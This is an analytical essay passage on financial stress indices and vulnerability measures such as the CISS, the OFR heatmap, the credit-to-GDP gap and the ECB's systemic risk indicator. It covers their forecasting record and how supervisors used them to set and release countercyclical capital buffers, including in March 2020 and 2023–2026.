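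The 2021 draft estimates the size of the effect with a model of the euro area from October 1998 to February 2020, using three monthly series: the CISS, a business survey and GDP growth. Unexpected changes in the CISS accounted on average for about 22 per cent of the variance of the model's forecast errors for growth. They were the dominant cause of the deep recession of 2008–09 but played only a minor part in the Covid-19 recession, despite the huge initial jump in the index. The model can't fully separate stress that causes a downturn from stress that reflects news of one. Bad survey results have a significant effect on the CISS only if the model allows the survey to move first within a month.

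Two tests from November 2026 suggest that financial data matter, but don't settle how much. In *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall*, Du, Escanciano and Pei (2026) studied the average growth rate within the worst outcomes, using 64 predictors for the G7 economies. For the United States, their test rejected a model based on past growth alone because some financial variables contained information that the model missed. Yet an automatic procedure that picks predictors for their forecasting value added none of these variables, apparently because their signal was too weak to improve the forecasts.

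In *Reading the Room with AI*, Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026) tested whether disagreement recorded in the minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee improves forecasts of growth over the next four quarters, compared with a model that already uses 123 economic and financial series. It did for the 70 forecasts from late 2008 to early 2026, mostly for the middle of the distribution. It helped for the lower part only once the model also included a financial conditions index, so they concluded that downside risk is primarily a matter of financial conditions. That supports Amburgey and McCracken, though only indirectly, because Ortiz and Rodrigo were testing the minutes.

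There is little evidence that stress measures give warning more than about a year ahead. An ECB working paper from April 2023 found that, in a panel of euro area countries, they helped predict the risk of bad growth one year ahead but not three or more years ahead. A year may be long enough for a central bank to cut interest rates, but it is a short time in which to make banks build up capital.

### What a rescue does to the reading

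Stress indices show only the stress that remains after the authorities have acted, so two episodes can have the same peak even if markets steadied on their own in one and needed a government guarantee for half the banking system in the other. Chavleishvili and Kremer suggest that researchers could estimate what the index would have been without the intervention. This would also show how much the intervention achieved, but it would require a model of how markets would have behaved without help.

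A large government rescue makes a crisis look smaller in a stress index, but lists of crises often count it as evidence that a crisis occurred. Laeven and Valencia, for example, record a banking crisis when they find both serious distress and significant government measures. This difference may explain some of the disagreements between indices and lists, although Chavleishvili and Kremer also find stressful episodes in the US index that appear in none of the lists.

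Successful rescues also make the forecasting record harder to interpret. Suppose the index jumps, the central bank responds with emergency loans, and no recession follows. In the statistics this looks like a false alarm, even if the loans prevented a recession. The evidence on growth therefore shows what tends to follow stress when officials respond as they usually do, and it could understate the damage that stress would do if nobody responded. A falling index is also a poor reason to withdraw support, because the support may be keeping the index down.

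### Three recent shocks

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, a large lender to American technology companies, failed after depositors withdrew their money within days. US stress indices rose sharply. Two days after the failure, the authorities promised to protect all the bank's depositors, and the Federal Reserve offered banks loans against their bonds at face value, which was above the market price. Stress soon subsided, but the bonds did not regain their value. The losses on the bonds had built up over the previous year as interest rates rose, and the St. Louis index has no series that measures them. The index rose because of the run, and it fell at least as much because of the rescue as because of any improvement in the banks.

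In April 2025 the US government itself caused the shock by announcing sweeping tariffs. Share prices plunged, volatility spiked, and the stress indices jumped again. Within days the government suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days, and markets recovered. This time no bank had failed, and the authorities had removed the cause of the stress, whereas in 2023 they had mostly contained its effects. The indices followed much the same path in both cases, rising steeply and falling fairly quickly.

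The reaction in March 2026 was much weaker. The war in Iran began on 28 February. According to FRED, the St. Louis index was −0.4432 for the week ending 27 February, then −0.4295, −0.3000, −0.3680 and −0.1828 over the next four weeks. Stress was rising, but a month into the war it was still below its long-run average. The index consists mostly of interest rates and the spreads between them, so a jump in the oil price affects it mainly by changing what borrowers pay or how nervous investors are.

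That same month, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises parts of the EU's financial markets, warned that the risks of market and systemic stress remained high. It cited expensive shares, geopolitical tensions and prices in different markets that increasingly moved together. ESMA had completed this assessment before the war began (Cyprus Mail, *EU markets regulator warns of high systemic stress and price swings*, 2026), and it said the first market reactions to the war had confirmed the weaknesses it had identified.

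ESMA and the St. Louis Fed cover different continents, but their findings could both be true of a single market. ESMA judged how likely a sudden fall in prices was and how far it might spread. The St. Louis index showed that US investors and lenders were, on the whole, still dealing with each other on normal terms. The index alone would have given a supervisor no reason to act in March 2026 or in June 2007.

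## Do vulnerability measures give earlier warning?

Most measures of vulnerability were rising in the years before 2007, when stress indices were close to their lowest readings. The rise is obvious on today's charts, but economists built many of these measures after the crisis, with inputs they knew had mattered. It is harder to establish what a supervisor could have seen at the time and how often the same measures would have given false alarms.

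### What the heatmaps show before 2007

In the OFR's heatmap, key indicators of property prices, mortgage credit and bank strength were elevated three to five years before the crisis. But a reader in 2004 would not have known which indicators were key. McLaughlin and colleagues point out that most of the 58 indicators measure weaknesses that had little to do with this crisis, and many were not high before it. They consider this appropriate, since the next crisis may start somewhere else.

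Some rows would have been red in any case, because every indicator is in the red band for a sixth of its quarters, or about four and a half years in data from 1990 to mid-2017. Debts and property prices move slowly, so the red quarters tend to come in long runs, and one of those runs can easily fall just before a given date. The fact that several related indicators were high at once is more persuasive.

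Scoring with hindsight probably helped too. Banks held more capital after the crisis than before it, so their earlier capital ratios look weaker in a ranking that includes the later years. The same banks look less vulnerable in the Federal Reserve staff's heatmap, where Aikman and colleagues found that bank leverage in late 2006 was not very high by historical standards, though it had been rising for several years.

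By mid-2004, nearly every category in Aikman and colleagues' heatmap except share valuations and business credit was orange or red, or clearly heading there. In 2006 and 2007, the overall index was close to its maximum of 1. Risk appetite, which covers high asset prices and easy lending standards, led the overall index by about a year, while weaknesses inside the financial sector lagged it by a few quarters. Aikman and colleagues suggest that investors first become keener on risk, then households and companies borrow more, and lenders' balance sheets become stretched last. They caution that this order may be specific to the 25 years they studied.

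Like the OFR's proposed market score, the index had fallen to a record low by the end of 2008, in the middle of the crisis. The staff concede that a supervisor would find it awkward to tell the public it was loosening its rules because of "low systemic vulnerability".

### Would the warning have been visible at the time?

Aikman and colleagues recalculated the overall index as it would have looked at earlier dates, using only the previous 25 years of data each time. The version for the end of 2005 shows vulnerability at a record high, well over a year before Europe's money markets seized up. This is the best evidence that the heatmap could have given a timely warning.

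They acknowledge that the test still relies on hindsight. They chose the indicators after the crisis, guided by research that followed it, and used revised data instead of the figures first published.

The recalculated index was also very high for most of the period from mid-1997 to 2000. Those years included the near-collapse of LTCM and the bubble in technology shares, but nothing on the scale of 2008, and the staff leave open whether the high readings are a strength or a flaw of the index. An official looking back from late 2002 would have seen a record high in 2000 followed by a fairly mild recession, and so would have had some reason to discount the next high reading.

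Aikman and colleagues also compared their index with the credit-to-GDP gap, a common official gauge of credit booms. The gap started rising only in 2005 and peaked in early 2009, after Lehman's failure. The index led it by about two years. They then tested whether past values of the index help predict the gap, first controlling only for the gap's own past values and then adding other predictors one after another. The table gives the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the index added no predictive power.

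| Data | Index and gap only | Plus GDP growth | Plus house prices | Plus bond spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | Below 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| As calculated at the time | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

There is little sign that the index would have helped an official who was already watching GDP growth to predict the future gap much better in real time. It did better at predicting the amount of credit itself, where the real-time probabilities stayed at 0.05 or below. Both exercises test predictions of credit, and a credit boom need not end in a crisis.

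They also compared the heatmap with an older index of financial stress and found that some vulnerability measures depend closely on stress. The overall vulnerability index had a correlation of only −0.20 with the stress index, but the average of the share, volatility and corporate debt components had a correlation of −0.87, so that part of the heatmap is close to an inverted stress index. A supervisor who already has a stress index learns little more from these components than that markets are calm. The property components, with a correlation of −0.29, contain much more separate information.

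### How economists score a warning

An early-warning measure can miss a crisis or give a false alarm. Lowering the threshold for an alarm reduces missed crises but increases false alarms.

To count these errors, economists first decide in which quarters a warning would have been correct. Detken, Fahr and Lang (2018), in *Predicting the likelihood and severity of financial crises over the medium term*, chose the period from twelve to five quarters before a crisis. A later signal leaves the authorities too little time to act.

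Suppose a measure stood at 9, 6 and 4 in three pre-crisis quarters, and at 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1 in five ordinary ones. Three possible thresholds give these results:

| Alarm if the reading is above | Pre-crisis quarters caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 5.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| 3.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of pre-crisis quarters caught against the share of ordinary quarters that set off false alarms, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises this trade-off in one number. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter has a higher reading than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The three pre-crisis and five ordinary readings here make 15 pairs. The 9 is higher than all five ordinary readings, the 6 is higher than four and the 4 is higher than three, so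 the AUC is 12 ÷ 15 = 0.80. A measure no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

A supervisor can't choose a threshold from the AUC alone, because the choice also depends on how bad a missed crisis is compared with a false alarm. Detken and colleagues weight the two errors equally and use relative usefulness, which is usually calculated as 1 minus the share of pre-crisis quarters missed, minus the false alarm rate. In the example, the lowest threshold does best, at 1 − 0 − 0.4 = 0.6. A supervisor who cared more about false alarms might still prefer a higher threshold.

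### The credit-to-GDP gap and its disputed trend

The best-known measure of vulnerability is the credit-to-GDP gap. If households and non-financial companies owe 160 per cent of GDP and the long-run trend is 150 per cent, the gap is 10 percentage points. The Basel III rules, the international standards for bank capital, use the gap as a guide for the countercyclical capital buffer.

Nobody can observe the trend, so it has to come from a formula. The usual one, the Hodrick-Prescott filter, chooses the trend values μ that minimise

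the sum of (cₜ − μₜ)² + λ × the sum of ((μₜ₊₁ − μₜ) − (μₜ − μₜ₋₁))²

where c is the actual ratio in each quarter. The first part penalises a trend that strays far from the data, and the second penalises a trend that bends. The higher λ is, the straighter the trend. Economists studying ordinary business cycles set λ to 1,600 for quarterly data. Credit cycles last about four times as long, and the usual conversion multiplies λ by 4⁴, which gives roughly 400,000. For the Basel gap, the filter runs again every quarter on the data up to that quarter, and only the last point of each trend counts.

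Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, compared several possible guides for the buffer and found that the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between the credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-run trend, performed best. Critics object that the gap is less reliable at the end of the series, where supervisors need it, because there are no later data to help estimate the trend.

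In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) used 63 successive versions of the data to reconstruct the credit-to-GDP gap that US officials would have calculated at the time. Later revisions to the gap were about as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from the trend, which shifted as new quarters were added, and little came from corrections to the debt and GDP figures. In late 2001 and again in the second quarter of 2003, the gap calculated at the time would have signaled a need for extra capital, while the final version would not. They estimate that acting on those signals would have held back the economy after the 2001 recession.

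It is doubtful that the 2003 signal was an error, though. With hindsight, both heatmaps show weaknesses building up at about that time, four years before the crisis. The final estimate of the 2003 gap is probably low partly because the much higher debt ratios of the following years pulled up the trend. If so, the later boom made the earlier one look normal, and the first estimate was more useful than the final one.

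Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accept that many of the criticisms have merit but argue that some rest on a misunderstanding of the indicator's purpose. If the gap is meant to predict crises, it matters little whether today's estimate matches the one economists will calculate for the same date in ten years.

Drehmann and Yetman (2021) tested this in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, using data from 41 economies from 1970 to 2017. They compared the standard gap with a simple five-year change and with a method proposed by the econometrician James Hamilton as a replacement. Hamilton's method uses a regression to forecast credit several years ahead and treats the forecast error as the gap. It performed poorly when they estimated the regression separately for each country. During a long boom, such as the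 American one of the early 2000s, fast credit growth raised the regression's forecasts, so the error never became very large. When they estimated one regression for all countries, the method did slightly better than the standard gap.

The improvement hardly matters in practice. About 30 per cent of the signals were wrong with every method. A supervisor who followed one of these gaps mechanically for ten years would get the wrong signal for about three years, and the best method would correct only three months of that.

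A simpler measure may be at least as good. Across 43 countries, Quast found that the filter's unstable trend leads to buffer decisions that are wrong in both direction and size, and that a plain two-year change avoids much of this. Detken and colleagues tested many credit and asset price measures on the euro area countries, Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The best single predictor of home-grown crises was the two-year change in bank credit relative to GDP, with an AUC of 0.84.

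They also describe how the gap can mislead in a long boom. If debt rises from 160 to 164 per cent of GDP while its trend rises from 150 to 155, the gap falls from 10 to 9 percentage points, although debt is still growing fast.

### The ECB's single number for vulnerability

Detken and colleagues combined the best predictors into one index, the systemic risk indicator, which Lang, Izzo and colleagues set out at greater length in *Anticipating the bust* (2019). Its domestic version has six inputs:

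| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Bank credit relative to GDP, two-year change | 36% |
| Current account balance relative to GDP (a deficit counts as risk) | 20% |
| House prices relative to income, three-year change | 17% |
| Share prices after inflation, three-year growth | 17% |
| Debt payments relative to income, two-year change | 5% |
| Total credit after inflation, two-year growth | 5% |

For each input, the calculation subtracts the median and divides by the standard deviation, both taken over all countries and years together. The index is the weighted sum of the results. Bank credit has a weight of 0.36, so if it is two standard deviations above its median and every other input is at its median, the index is 0.36 × 2 = 0.72. The weights come from a regression and are chosen to best identify the period from twelve to five quarters before a crisis. Unlike the CISS, the index does not adjust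 for correlations, so each input's contribution is easy to see.

A second component measures risk from abroad by averaging the domestic indices of foreign countries, weighted by how exposed the home country's banks are to each. Germany's domestic index, for example, was subdued before 2008, but its foreign component rose considerably from 2003 as German banks increased their exposure to booming countries.

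The combined index starts to rise about five years before a crisis, on average, and peaks one to two years before it. Its AUC is about 0.85 for all crises in the sample, against 0.67 for the credit-to-GDP gap. The domestic index reaches 0.88 for home-grown crises alone. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index is associated with GDP growth about 4 percentage points lower three to four years later. Stress indices have predicted growth only over much shorter horizons.

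The comparison with the gap is somewhat unfair, because the regression fitted the weights to the same crises used to calculate the AUC. Detken and colleagues therefore ran a second test that starts in 2000 and uses only earlier data at each step. The domestic index had a relative usefulness of 0.52, against 0.38 for the two-year change in bank credit. Even this test isn't fully independent, because they had picked the inputs partly by how well each performed in the same exercise.

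An index with a usefulness of 0.52 can still give most of its alarms at the wrong time. It could, for example, miss 25 per cent of the pre-crisis quarters and give a false alarm in 23 per cent of the others. Drehmann and Yetman put the frequency of crises at one every 20 to 25 years. In 25 years, 8 quarters would then deserve a warning and 92 wouldn't. The index would signal in 6 of the 8, but also in about 21 of the 92, so nearly four out of five alarms would come at the wrong time. Some of those would only be early or late, so they wouldn't be entirely wasted. A supervisor who sees the index cross its threshold should think a crisis more likely than usual, but probably not likely.

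The ECB's indicator also shows that either stress or vulnerability can be reported as a single number or a dashboard, though people often associate single numbers with stress and dashboards with vulnerability. The OFR reports vulnerability in 58 rows, while the ECB's indicator combines it into one number, as the CISS does for stress. One could also show the fifteen inputs of the CISS as a heatmap. Chavleishvili, Kremer and Lund-Thomsen use both ECB measures in a model of the euro area, the vulnerability indicator for the risk of a future crisis and the CISS for the severity of a current one. Around 2008 the vulnerability indicator was high, and the CISS then rose sharply.

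### Too few crises to learn from

These results come from a small sample. Detken and colleagues had data on the domestic index for only 19 home-grown crises, many of which were not independent events. The median of the combined index across the euro area has peaked only three times since the early 1980s, so in some respects the sample is closer to three episodes than to 19.

There have been so few crises that researchers can easily reach different conclusions about what causes them. Aikman and colleagues list separate studies that emphasize bank capital, bank lending and short-term funding, each with statistical support. All three probably matter, but the sample is too small for a regression to show it. Partly for this reason, the Federal Reserve staff averaged 14 components, which avoids having to estimate weights but adds no evidence.

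Neither the United States nor the euro area has had another banking crisis on the scale of 2008, so the years since 2018 provide little evidence on whether the measures would catch one, though they can reveal false alarms. In 2015, Federal Reserve staff made something like a forecast when they wrote that high risk appetite pointed to a possible broad increase in vulnerability over the next few years. Outsiders can't easily check it, because the Federal Reserve updated the heatmap internally and, as McLaughlin and colleagues noted in 2018, did not publish the results.

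The ECB's indicator was low for the median euro area country in 2018, and the next severe stress came with the pandemic in March 2020. Chavleishvili and colleagues treat that episode as a different kind of event because it did not grow out of a financial boom. That is reasonable, but it means a low reading does not rule out severe stress caused by shocks from outside the financial system.

The measures also miss some vulnerabilities entirely. The OFR's heatmap omits hedge fund leverage, and the Federal Reserve staff used lending by broker-dealers as a rough substitute, which leaves out the leverage that funds obtain through derivatives. This gap matters more now that hedge funds have grown.

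### The bank failures of March 2023

Losses on Silicon Valley Bank's bonds had built up for a year before the run, and most of its deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit. A vulnerability monitor should therefore have had a chance of catching the weakness.

The inputs to the Federal Reserve staff's heatmap suggest that it would have been poor at detecting the problem early. It measures bank leverage with three capital ratios, but US accounting rules let banks value bonds at cost if they plan to hold them to maturity, so those ratios left out much of the loss. Another input is the ratio of loans to deposits, and a bank that buys bonds instead of lending looks safe on that measure. Two other inputs were more relevant, the gap between the maturities of banks' assets and liabilities and the amount of funding vulnerable to runs, which includes uninsured deposits. However, the heatmap averages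 the maturity gap with the loan-to-deposit ratio in a single component, so a low loan-to-deposit ratio could have offset a large maturity gap and left the component looking ordinary.

All of these are also totals or averages for the whole sector, so they can't show that a few banks had both large bond losses and depositors who were likely to withdraw at the same time. The credit-to-GDP gap and the ECB's indicator would not have helped either, since neither includes data on the value of banks' bonds. A supervisor needed the accounts of individual banks, with the bonds valued at market prices.

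The rescue makes it unclear how to score vulnerability measures on this episode, as it does for stress indices. If a list of crises leaves out March 2023, a measure that was high in 2022 is counted as a false alarm and one that was low is counted as correct.

Even a monitor that had picked up the bond losses could not have predicted when the run would happen. ECB researchers have recently tried to address this with an indicator called SPOT, which uses AI to estimate how likely and how severe possible trigger events are. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring* (2026), it draws on millions of financial news reports, an approach similar to Danielsson's suggestion that the ECB read the newspapers. Testing such a tool on past events brings back look-ahead bias in a new form, because a language model given news from June 2007 may have been trained on later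 texts that describe what happened next.

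## How do supervisors use the two together when they decide?

The countercyclical capital buffer is the clearest case of supervisors using both kinds of measure for one decision. An authority needs evidence of growing vulnerability to raise the buffer, and evidence that stress has arrived to lower it. It needs the evidence of vulnerability early because banks get up to twelve months' notice of an increase, and the evidence of stress quickly because a cut takes effect at once.

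### From a credit gap to a buffer rate

The Basel Committee, the group of bank supervisors that wrote the Basel III rules, set out a common starting point in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). Each authority calculates the credit-to-GDP gap and converts it into a buffer rate, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets (a bank's assets, with riskier ones counted more heavily). The rate is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points and 2.5 per cent from a gap of 10. Between the two it rises in a straight line:

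guide rate = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625

A gap of 6 percentage points gives a rate of 1.25 per cent, so a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €1.25 billion of capital. EU authorities set the actual rate in steps of 0.25 percentage points.

The Basel Committee preferred the credit-to-GDP gap to property and share prices as a guide for setting the countercyclical capital buffer. Those prices also rose above trend before crises, but they tended to fall back well before banks got into trouble, so a rule based on them would have released the buffer too early. Low bank losses were not a useful guide either, because losses are low in both mild and excessive upswings.

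The gap has the opposite fault. It stays high for too long and can rise in a recession. Suppose private debt is 160 per cent of GDP and the trend is 155, which gives a gap of 5 and a guide rate of just under 1 per cent. If GDP then falls by 5 per cent while debt and trend stay the same, the ratio rises to 168, the gap to 13, and the guide rate to its maximum. A supervisor who followed the formula would demand more capital during a slump. The Basel Committee warns about this case and expects authorities to use the guide as a reference point that need not dominate their decision.

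### What the ESRB added for the release

The European Systemic Risk Board's *guidance for setting countercyclical buffer rates* (2014) divides the evidence by phase. For building the buffer, authorities should start from the Basel guide and add other signs of excessive lending:

- overvalued property
- fast credit growth
- current account deficits
- weak bank balance sheets
- heavy debt payments relative to income
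- underpriced risk, such as rapid growth in share prices

When deciding whether to keep, reduce or fully release the buffer, supervisors should look at stress in the markets where banks borrow and at a general stress measure such as the CISS.

This is the closest thing in official guidance to a rule for combining the two instruments. It gives a numerical formula for building up the buffer, but no particular CISS reading triggers a release. The ESRB found that market prices gave the best release signals in most member states, but few of those series were long enough for a thorough test, so it asks for "greater judgement" in the release phase. One of its two examples of a funding measure also relies on LIBOR, whose discontinuation forced the US indices to change.

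The Basel Committee had a similar worry about credit spreads. Spreads rose quickly when trouble started in 2007, but only the United States had data covering more than one cycle. Spreads there moved more around the mild recession of 2001 than in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which made the 2001 episode look worse. The committee advises against releasing the buffer based on spreads alone.

Authorities were already departing from the guide when they built up buffers before the pandemic. Credit gaps were negative in most EU countries in 2019, so the formula gave a rate of zero. Yet the European Systemic Risk Board's *A Review of Macroprudential Policy in the EU in 2019* (2020) shows positive buffers both in countries with deeply negative gaps and in those with gaps near zero. Ireland had a buffer of 1 per cent despite having one of the most negative gaps. Some authorities thought that past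 lending booms had pushed the trend up too far. Others wanted capital in place before they could be sure they needed it. If all of them had followed the formula, some would have had nothing to release in March 2020.

### The releases of March 2020

Fourteen European countries had a positive buffer, or had announced one, at the end of 2019. By 31 March 2020, twelve of them had cut the rate or cancelled planned increases. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Norway did so in part, and nine went to zero:

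| Country | Rate before the release | Increase already announced |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2.5% | None |
| Iceland | 2% | None |
| Denmark | 1% | To 2% by the end of 2020 |
| United Kingdom | 1% | To 2% in December 2020 |
| Ireland | 1% | None |
| Lithuania | 1% | None |
| France | 0.25% | To 0.5% in April 2020 |
| Belgium | 0% | To 0.5% in July 2020 |
| Germany | 0% | To 0.25% in July 2020 |

The other two were Luxembourg and Slovakia. According to the European Central Bank's *Macroprudential policy measures*, Luxembourg kept its rate of 0.25 per cent and its planned increase. Slovakia, which had planned to raise its rate to 2 per cent in August 2020, set it at 1 per cent instead.

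Denmark acted early. Its Systemic Risk Council records that the business minister released the buffer on 12 March so that banks would not hold back loans for lack of capital. The decision came between the calm US stress readings of late February and the near-record ones of late March, at a time when the coming stress was already clear from the news.

The Central Bank of Ireland (2020) gave more of its reasoning when it confirmed its own release on 1 April. It cited market stress above its level around the Brexit referendum, which pointed to possible losses for Irish banks. It also cited the damage that public health measures would do to the economy, which no market index measures directly. The stress data showed how the shock compared with earlier ones, while the forecast of losses came from elsewhere. The release freed about €1 billion of capital, and the central bank promised not to announce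 an increase before 2021.

The amounts were modest across the euro area. The European Central Bank said national measures since 11 March had freed more than €20 billion of capital, including capital from other buffers. The table shows that Germany and France had very little to release, and Italy and Spain had a rate of zero. This supports the argument in Mack's (2021) policy paper that Europe had limited macroprudential room when the pandemic hit. The stress signal was clear enough, but earlier decisions on vulnerability had left supervisors in much of Europe with little to release in response.

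### Does a release on a stress signal get it backwards?

In 2017, Danielsson objected to the ESRB's advice on the CISS. He wrote that authorities that followed it would be procyclical, letting capital ratios fall "at the very moment they should be increasing them".

The usual reply is that a buffer exists to be used under stress. Losses reduce the capital a bank has, whatever the supervisor does, while releasing the buffer lowers only the capital it must have. For example, a bank might have €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, €12 billion of capital and a total requirement of 11 per cent, including a countercyclical buffer of 2 points. If it loses €2 billion, the remaining €10 billion is below the requirement. Unless it can raise new capital, it has to shrink its risk-weighted assets to about €91 billion to meet it, mainly by lending less. If the authority releases the buffer, the requirement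 drops to 9 per cent, and €10 billion is enough capital for about €111 billion of risk-weighted assets. When every bank is in this position, keeping the old requirement means less credit for the whole economy and, quite possibly, more losses.

In principle, a bank could use its buffer without an official release if it accepted limits on its dividends. Supervisors worry that banks avoid this because falling below the threshold looks bad to investors. An official release removes the threshold.

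Danielsson feared that officials would take a low CISS, such as the 0.0518 recorded in August 2017, as a sign of safety. That would be a serious mistake, but the ESRB's guidance doesn't encourage it. Under the guidance, authorities base the decision to build the buffer on debt, property prices and similar evidence, and use stress measures to help identify when risks have materialised.

His objection is stronger in two other situations. In one, banks pay the released capital out to shareholders, so it absorbs no losses and supports no lending. The Basel guidance does not automatically restrict such payouts, but supervisors can forbid them, and the Central Bank of Ireland said it expected banks not to use the capital for dividends.

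The other situation is a false alarm. The CISS jumped after the Brexit vote of June 2016, and in July the Bank of England released the 0.5 per cent buffer it had asked for that spring. In June 2017 it decided to raise the buffer back to 0.5 per cent, and that November to 1 per cent, but increases normally take effect only after a year. If a banking crisis had come in early 2017, the Bank would have had nothing to release. Because cuts take effect faster than increases, an authority that reacts to every spike will often be without a buffer.

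On balance, the reply is more convincing for a shock that threatens large losses, but Danielsson is right that supervisors can't use a stress index to tell such a shock from a scare. March 2020 doesn't settle how well buffer releases work. Sweden's authority was impressed enough by the effect of its own release that it redesigned its framework so that it would have a buffer to cut. But governments and central banks were supporting borrowers and markets on a huge scale at the same time, and the shock had not started with bad lending.

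### Holding a buffer in normal times

After the pandemic, many authorities stopped waiting for signs of excess before requiring a countercyclical capital buffer. They adopted a positive neutral rate, which keeps the buffer above zero even when risks are neither low nor high. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) reports that at least 17 jurisdictions had such a framework or were introducing one, with target rates from 0.5 to 2 per cent. Some had done so before the pandemic. The Czech Republic, Lithuania and the United Kingdom already had a standard rate of 1 per cent in 2019, and the Bank of England had just decided to double the UK rate.

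One reason for a neutral rate is that shocks such as a pandemic are unrelated to the credit cycle, so credit gaps won't predict them. Another is that authorities may recognise systemic risk too late or underestimate it, as they told the Basel Committee. A neutral rate makes these errors less harmful, because an authority that misses a boom still has a buffer to release if it started from 2 per cent rather than zero.

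The drawback is that banks hold more capital in ordinary years, unless the authority lowers another requirement in return, as the Bank of England did when it raised its neutral rate. Countries also disagree about what the neutral rate is for. Some add it to the buffer for credit booms, which raises the peak, while others keep the same peak and start building the buffer earlier. Hong Kong first had to change its law, which had allowed a buffer only when credit growth was excessive.

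Supervisors who set a neutral rate still have to decide when to release the buffer. Estonia has split its buffer into a base part and a cyclical part. If risks fade smoothly, the central bank can cut the cyclical part gradually, and in a deep recession or a large financial shock it can cut both to zero at once. Hong Kong halved its rate to 0.5 per cent in October 2024 to give banks more room to finance the private sector, which shows that a weak economy can justify a cut even without a market panic.

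According to the ESRB, 25 countries in the European Economic Area had a positive countercyclical buffer rate in force or announced by the end of March 2026, and 17 of them followed a neutral approach. Greece was raising its rate to 0.5 per cent although it judged cyclical risks to be limited. Bulgaria was raising its rate to 2.25 per cent because credit was growing strongly. Euro area banks held €82.4 billion more in countercyclical buffers in the third quarter of 2025 than three years earlier, an increase about four times as large as the amount freed by all the national measures of March 2020. Most of their buffer capital is still in buffers that authorities don't expect to lower in a crisis.

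The current international text, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), mentions the neutral rate only in a footnote, as an option. It keeps the credit gap as the common reference and repeats that the gap doesn't work well in some places or at some times.

### Where judgement enters

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which sets the UK buffer, has the most explicit procedure of the three bodies considered here. According to the Basel Committee, the UK committee first looks at core indicators of private debt and asset prices, and aims for a buffer rate of about 2 per cent when these are near their long-run averages. It then uses stress tests, which estimate banks' losses in a hypothetical recession, to judge whether banks could withstand a severe downturn. The more vulnerable the system looks, the harsher the hypothetical recession.

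The vulnerability indicators help the committee decide how severe a stress to test for, and the stress test estimates the effect on banks' losses and capital. The committee still judges how much weight to give the results when it sets the buffer rate. Relying on a formula could have left the buffer too small in 2007. The Bank of England's analysis suggests that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 per cent that year to absorb their losses without severely restricting loans, but the Basel guide stops at 2.5 per cent. As of late 2024, no authority had ever set a rate above that.

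In its *Financial Stability Report*, the Federal Reserve uses judgement mainly to choose the four vulnerabilities and to interpret ambiguous signals, such as a small extra yield on corporate bonds. The report informs decisions but does not determine any particular one, such as a buffer rate. The Basel Committee does not list the United States among the jurisdictions with a neutral rate.

The ESRB's General Board, where central bankers and supervisors from across the EU meet, can't set buffers either. It issues warnings and recommendations, and the authorities that receive a recommendation must comply or explain why not. The board also rates the main risks, and in March 2026 it used three levels, which the ESRB's annual report colours yellow for systemic, orange for elevated and red for severe. The summaries of the ESRB's published warnings don't use colours.

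The ESRB's growth-at-risk model relates financial stress and vulnerability, along with bank capital and policy measures, to the worst likely outcomes for economic growth. The aim is to judge whether banks are resilient enough for the risks they face. Because the model depends on past relationships, the ESRB wants it to inform a discussion that includes expert judgement, "rather than a mechanical rule".

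The European Systemic Risk Board's conclusions at its meeting of 25 June 2026 went well beyond what any of its indicators could have measured. *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026), published on 2 July, reports that the board found macro-financial risks had abated after the announcement of an agreement to end the war in the Middle East, but judged that cyber risk had become severe. The board called the abilities of frontier AI models, the most capable ones, a structural increase in systemic cyber risk to the EU financial system.

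The ESRB released a new issue of its dashboard on the same day as this statement, but the dashboard has no cyber section. The available data on cyber incidents were fairly reassuring. In 2025, 24 per cent of the large banks under ECB supervision reported at least one major cyber incident, but none of the incidents was critical, and the ESRB described the sector's resilience as stable. But the ESRB had also warned in its annual report that AI might suddenly let attackers with modest skills carry out advanced attacks.

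The board was therefore responding to what the new models could do, before any large loss showed up in a time series. That is probably the right order for a new kind of danger, since the indicator would move only after an attack. But outsiders have no time series to check the rating against, and no threshold for when it should be lowered.

In June 2025 the ESRB's board also agreed to build a more integrated risk assessment across sectors and countries, following the advice of a review group. One part is a regular analysis of whether policy is tight enough for the level of risk. The other is a stress test of the whole financial system, which will extend an existing ECB model. It combines detailed data that firms already report with assumptions about how banks, funds and insurers react when prices fall. Staff can then trace how sales by one group cause losses for another, without asking the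 firms to take part.

Neither the CISS nor the dashboard can do this. The new test will depend heavily on its assumptions about behaviour, which are hardest to check for the rare events that matter most. Work on both parts had only begun by the end of March 2026.

### Which of the OFR's instruments lasted

In 2017, the OFR set two instruments side by side, its Financial Stress Index and the heatmap in its *Financial System Vulnerabilities Monitor*. It still updates the index every day, but it discontinued the heatmap after the fourth quarter of 2019, according to a notice on the monitor's page. The OFR gave no reason in the notice.

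The heatmap may have ended partly because it was harder to maintain, though this is a guess. It needed indicators from many sources and more decisions by staff, while the index runs on daily market data. The deep staff cuts planned for 2026 came too late to explain the heatmap's end. Its final readings describe the quarter before the pandemic, so we don't know how it would have scored the years that followed.

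The OFR still watches vulnerabilities. It now lists separate monitors for hedge funds, money market funds, short-term funding and the largest banks. The first two cover areas where the heatmap had gaps.

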